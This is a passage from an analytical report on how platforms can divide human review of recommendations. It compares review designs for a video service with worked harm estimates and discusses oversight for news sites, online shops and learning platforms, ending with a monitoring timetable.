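| Session reviews (360 at ten minutes each) | 3,600 |
| Spare time for surges | 7,200 |

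Views are similarly concentrated on real services. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) reports that on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, the top 0.1% of videos with at least one view received 58.8% of views, and the bottom 80% received 1.6%. Among the TikTok videos collected for *#TulsaFlop* (2020), which were not a random sample, the top 1% received 76% of plays and the top 10% received 93%.

Covering the top 5% would still take a very large staff on the largest platforms. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) estimated that users posted 269 million times on one day in April 2024. At 360 reviews per person, judging 5% of those posts would take about 37,400 reviewers a day. Judging the top 0.1% would take about 750 and would cover well over half of all views if TikTok's views were distributed like Kuaishou's.

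Ranking by reach also lowers the cost of a given reduction in harm. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, reviewing enough tweets to find 80% of the hateful ones in eight languages would have cost 16.6% of Twitter's annual revenue. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would have cost 7.9%, because two-thirds of hateful tweets had no early engagement.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

The comparison gives the service 100 points of harm a day and estimates how many each design prevents. It rests on these assumptions:

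- Views of rule-breaking videos cause 70 points, and sequences of acceptable videos cause 30.
- One upload in 200 breaks the rules, whether popular or not, and every view of a rule-breaking video does equal harm.
- A second reviewer checks every video that the first one flags. Together they catch 81% of violations and wrongly exclude 0.25% of harmless videos.
- Advance review prevents all the harm from a violation it catches, since the first audience is small.
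- Reports and classifiers find the videos responsible for 80% of rule-breaking views, but reviewers reach them only after half of those views.
- Changes based on full sampling cut rule-breaking views by 20% and harm from sequences by 50%.
- Changes based on the mixture's smaller samples cut harm from sequences by 40%. To avoid double counting, the mixture gets no credit for any effect on rule-breaking views.
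- The mixture's reviews of flagged videos outside the top 5% prevent half as much of those videos' harm as full flag review would.
- Software acts on near-certain violations in the same way under every design, so the comparison leaves them out.

The reviewers' accuracy comes from the earlier example of second reviews, but the split of harm and the effects of changing the system are guesses. The mixture's 40% is close to the 50% under full sampling because 20 times as many session reviews make an estimate only about 4.5 times as precise.

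The points prevented are then:

- Advance review: 70 × 0.92 × 0.81 = 52
- Flag review: 70 × 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.81 = 23
- Sampling: (70 × 0.2) + (30 × 0.5) = 29
- Mixture: (70 × 0.90 × 0.81) + 1 from flagged videos + (30 × 0.4) = 64

### The trade-offs

| | Advance review | Flag review | Sampling | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stopped early | 52 points, before most views | 23 points, halfway through the views | 29 points, but only weeks or months later | 64 points, 52 of them from reviews |
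| Harm missed | 48 points, including all harm from sequences | 77 points, including all harm from sequences | 71 points, mostly from rule-breaking videos | 36 points |
| Harmless videos delayed per day | 135,900 | None | None | 99,500 |
| Burden on reviewers | Repetitive, with one violation in 200 videos | More distressing, with one violation in 20 | Varied, but slow and demanding | Staff can rotate between tasks |
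| Fairness to small creators and languages | Small creators seldom wait, but their viewers get little protection | Depends on who reports and how well classifiers handle each language | Good, if every language has its own sample | Good, if managers leave the reserved reviews alone |
| Resistance to commercial pressure | Weak, because it delays the most profitable videos | Weak, because it leaves the ranking alone | Strong evidence, but managers can ignore it | Strongest, if results are tied to guardrail metrics |
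| What it teaches | How often popular videos break the rules | More about problems already suspected | What the other methods miss, and possible causes | Most of what sampling teaches, more slowly |

The mixture's 12-point lead over advance review comes entirely from changes to the feed. If managers ignore the session reviews, the mixture prevents 52 points, the same as advance review. The comparison also makes the other three designs look better than they are, because they leave no time for appeals.

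The main objection to the mixture is delay, because 199 harmless videos wait for every one that breaks the rules. A wait of minutes is tolerable, but a wait of a day is hard to defend. Capping recommendations during the wait would be gentler than holding the videos completely. A single reviewer would catch 450 violations among the 100,000 videos but wrongly exclude about 5,000 harmless ones. Adding the second check would reduce wrongful exclusions to about 250, while lowering the number of violations caught to 405.

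*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes Meta's approach as scoring each post by (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. This makes reviewers less likely to miss a serious threat with few views than ranking by reach alone would. With a constant of 10,000, a threat with 600 predicted views and a severity of 50 scores 530,000, while a mild insult with 200,000 predicted views and a severity of 1 scores 210,000. Without the constant, the insult would rank first, with a score of 200,000 against 30,000 for the threat.

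### When the ranking changes

Advance review depends on predicting which videos will spread. The Kuaishou and TikTok figures describe videos that had already become popular, so covering 90% of views in advance would require an almost perfect forecast. The next table shows how the points prevented change as the forecast gets worse and as sequences cause more of the harm.

| Views covered by the forecast top 5% | Harm from sequences | Advance review | Flag review | Sampling | Mixture |
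|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 52 | 23 | 29 | 64 |
| 50% | 30% | 29 | 23 | 29 | 46 |
| 20% | 30% | 12 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| 90% | 70% | 22 | 10 | 41 | 50 |
| 20% | 70% | 5 | 10 | 41 | 37 |

When sequences cause 30% of the harm, advance review does worse than sampling if the forecast covers less than about 49% of views, and worse than flag review if it covers less than 38%. The mixture does better than sampling until coverage falls to about 12%. If the forecast covers 90% of views, sampling does better than the mixture only when sequences cause more than about 85% of the harm. If it covers 20% of views, sampling does better when sequences cause more than about 48% of the harm.

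The service can avoid relying on forecasts by holding each video for review once it reaches a set number of views. Suppose the limit is 1,000 views and only the 100,000 most popular videos reach it. Those videos get 100 million of the day's billion views before review, so advance review covers 80% of all views instead of 90%. A forecast would have to cover more than 80% to do better. The hold only works if the software counts views quickly, since a fast-spreading video can pass 1,000 in minutes.

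The share of harm from sequences is harder to establish because there is no agreed way to compare the harm of watching one violent video with that of watching sad videos for a month. The service could ask reviewers and users to rate both kinds of harm, then compare the designs using several weightings. If the mixture does best under all of them, managers don't need to know the exact share.

### News, shops and learning platforms

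The right amount of review also depends on how much an error costs and how far it spreads. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a simple formula for AI agents that can be adapted to recommendations:

share to leave unreviewed = (cost of a review − harm) ÷ (2 × spread × harm)

Here harm is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and spread measures how quickly errors multiply. With a spread of 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% if harm is 0.3 times the cost of a review, and 8% if it is 0.8 times the cost. If harm exceeds the cost, it is best to review everything. Nobody has measured these quantities, so people can use the formula to reason about oversight but not to set staffing levels.

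A news site has few articles, and its journalists have already checked them. At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, editors place the top four articles on the front page and three or four others further down. They also choose which articles the software may use to fill the rest of the page, which can be up to 90% of it, and they can override the software's rules.

In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues tested a new article ranking with about 58,000 subscribers for 34 days. A reader's predicted interest made up 20% of an article's score, and general measures (popularity, recency and past clicks) made up the rest. Suppose an important story scores 80 out of 100 on the general measures and 0 on one reader's predicted interest, while a lifestyle article scores 50 on the general measures and 100 on interest. The important story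 still ranks first, with 64 points (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0) to the lifestyle article's 60 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100).

Readers with the personalised ranking clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, compared with 52% in the other group. The number of different articles shown each day rose from 142 to 245. The test is evidence that strong editorial control can coexist with personalisation, but it did not measure harm, so it does not show that such control prevents mistakes.

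Reviewing every article also doesn't catch bad combinations of articles. An engineer interviewed for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) recalled a recommender linking a report on arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors objected that the pairing might be inappropriate. A news site should therefore review its articles in advance and check a sample of the combinations its software creates.

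Combinations matter even more in an online shop. In September 2017, Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's "frequently bought together" feature had grouped chemicals that could be combined to make explosives. Each product was legal to sell, so reviewers checking each listing separately would have approved them all. Amazon said it was reviewing its website.

A shop with a million products has about 500 billion possible pairs, far too many to check. But if staff list 2,000 hazardous products and the software shows ten suggestions beside each, reviewers have only 20,000 pairs to check. At one minute each, this would take one reviewer 56 working days, or eight reviewers seven days. The shop could leave suggestions off those pages until the work was done.

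Shops also have a conflict of interest over ranking. Kennedy and colleagues note that recommenders can bury small sellers beneath products that are already popular, and that critics accuse large platforms of favouring their own goods. Sampling is a good way to check for this. Reviewers could choose the best match for each sampled search without seeing the seller's name or the shop's ranking, and someone without a sales target should run the test. If the shop's own products come first on 30% of 1,000 sampled pages but reviewers prefer them on only 20%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

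Kennedy and colleagues report that teachers on learning platforms usually see what the system did only afterwards, in dashboards and reports. By then, a pupil may have spent weeks on exercises that are too easy. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar arrangement for three months. Eight university tutors each checked at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The assistant was a chatbot, not a recommender, but the tutors also saw its decisions only after the students had.

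Staff changed the assistant in response to the tutors' comments only once, in week nine, because the lecturer first wanted to check the quality of the feedback. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments helped. They also lacked a shared standard, and one noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as desirable in another. New tools for filtering conversations and sharing them with colleagues made the work more interesting, but the tutors were still unsure whether their comments had any effect.

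For a learning platform, setting limits beforehand is better than having teachers approve each recommendation. *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning Closing the Diagnostic Pedagogical Loop* (2025) describes systems in which teachers choose the permitted materials and decide what evidence justifies each step, and software selects within those limits. A teacher with 30 pupils who each get 20 exercises a day cannot approve 600 recommendations a day. But the software could require the teacher's approval before moving a pupil to an easier level, which might happen three times a week. Teachers could then use the dashboard to look for patterns, such as one group of pupils getting easier work than their test results justify.

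### A maintenance timetable

All these designs need regular checks, because forecasts, reviewers and users change. A single bad result usually calls for a repair, but the results in this table should lead the video service to redesign its oversight by moving reviews from one use to another or changing how it selects videos.

| When | What to check | Result that triggers a redesign | Who answers for it | Basis for the interval |
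|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Waiting times by language, held videos and alarms | The slowest 1% of reviews take over four hours on three days in a week | Head of review operations | Judgement |
| Monthly | Random audit, reviewers' test items, session reviews and the share of views that advance review covers | The classifier picks out under 75% of violations, or advance review covers under 80% of views | Head of measurement | Calculation from sample sizes |
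| At each model change | Guardrail metrics during staged release, the view forecast and the accuracy of any AI reviewer | Two releases in a quarter cross a harm limit for the same reason | Head of launch review | Evidence from past failures |
| Yearly | Holdout group, an unannounced drill, old labels and the estimated split of harm | Harm exceeds the yearly limit, or sequences cause more than half of it | Head of compliance, reporting to the board | Partly law, partly evidence |

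Checking waiting times daily is a judgement, because nobody has tested whether it works better than checking hourly or weekly. A surge can create a backlog of thousands within a day, so a weekly check would be too slow. A news site may need to check more often. Aftenposten, for example, retrains its personalised model every three hours.

The monthly interval is based on the earlier calculations of how long test items and the random audit take to give a usable estimate. The 75% trigger is the lower end of the margin around the classifier's earlier result of 80%. The 80% trigger is the point where waiting for 1,000 views works as well as forecasting.

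Checks at each model change have the strongest support, because a new model can make mistakes that the old one did not. Staff also need the daily alarms, because these checks can miss a fault that has no noticeable effect at first. Facebook's ranking fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until 2021.

The yearly interval matches that of the risk assessments and audits that European law requires of the largest platforms. Long experiments such as Pandora's also support checking the holdout group yearly. No comparable evidence supports holding one drill a year, or rerunning the comparison when sequences cause more than half of the harm. Both are judgements that the service should revise with experience.

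One executive outside the product team should be accountable for how all the reviews are divided. Otherwise the head of operations could meet a waiting-time target by taking reviewers away from the random audit, and the head of measurement wouldn't find out until the end of the month. The executive should also tell reviewers each month which of their findings led to a change and why the others did not. The study of eight tutors supports giving this feedback regularly, but it is too small to establish that monthly is often enough.
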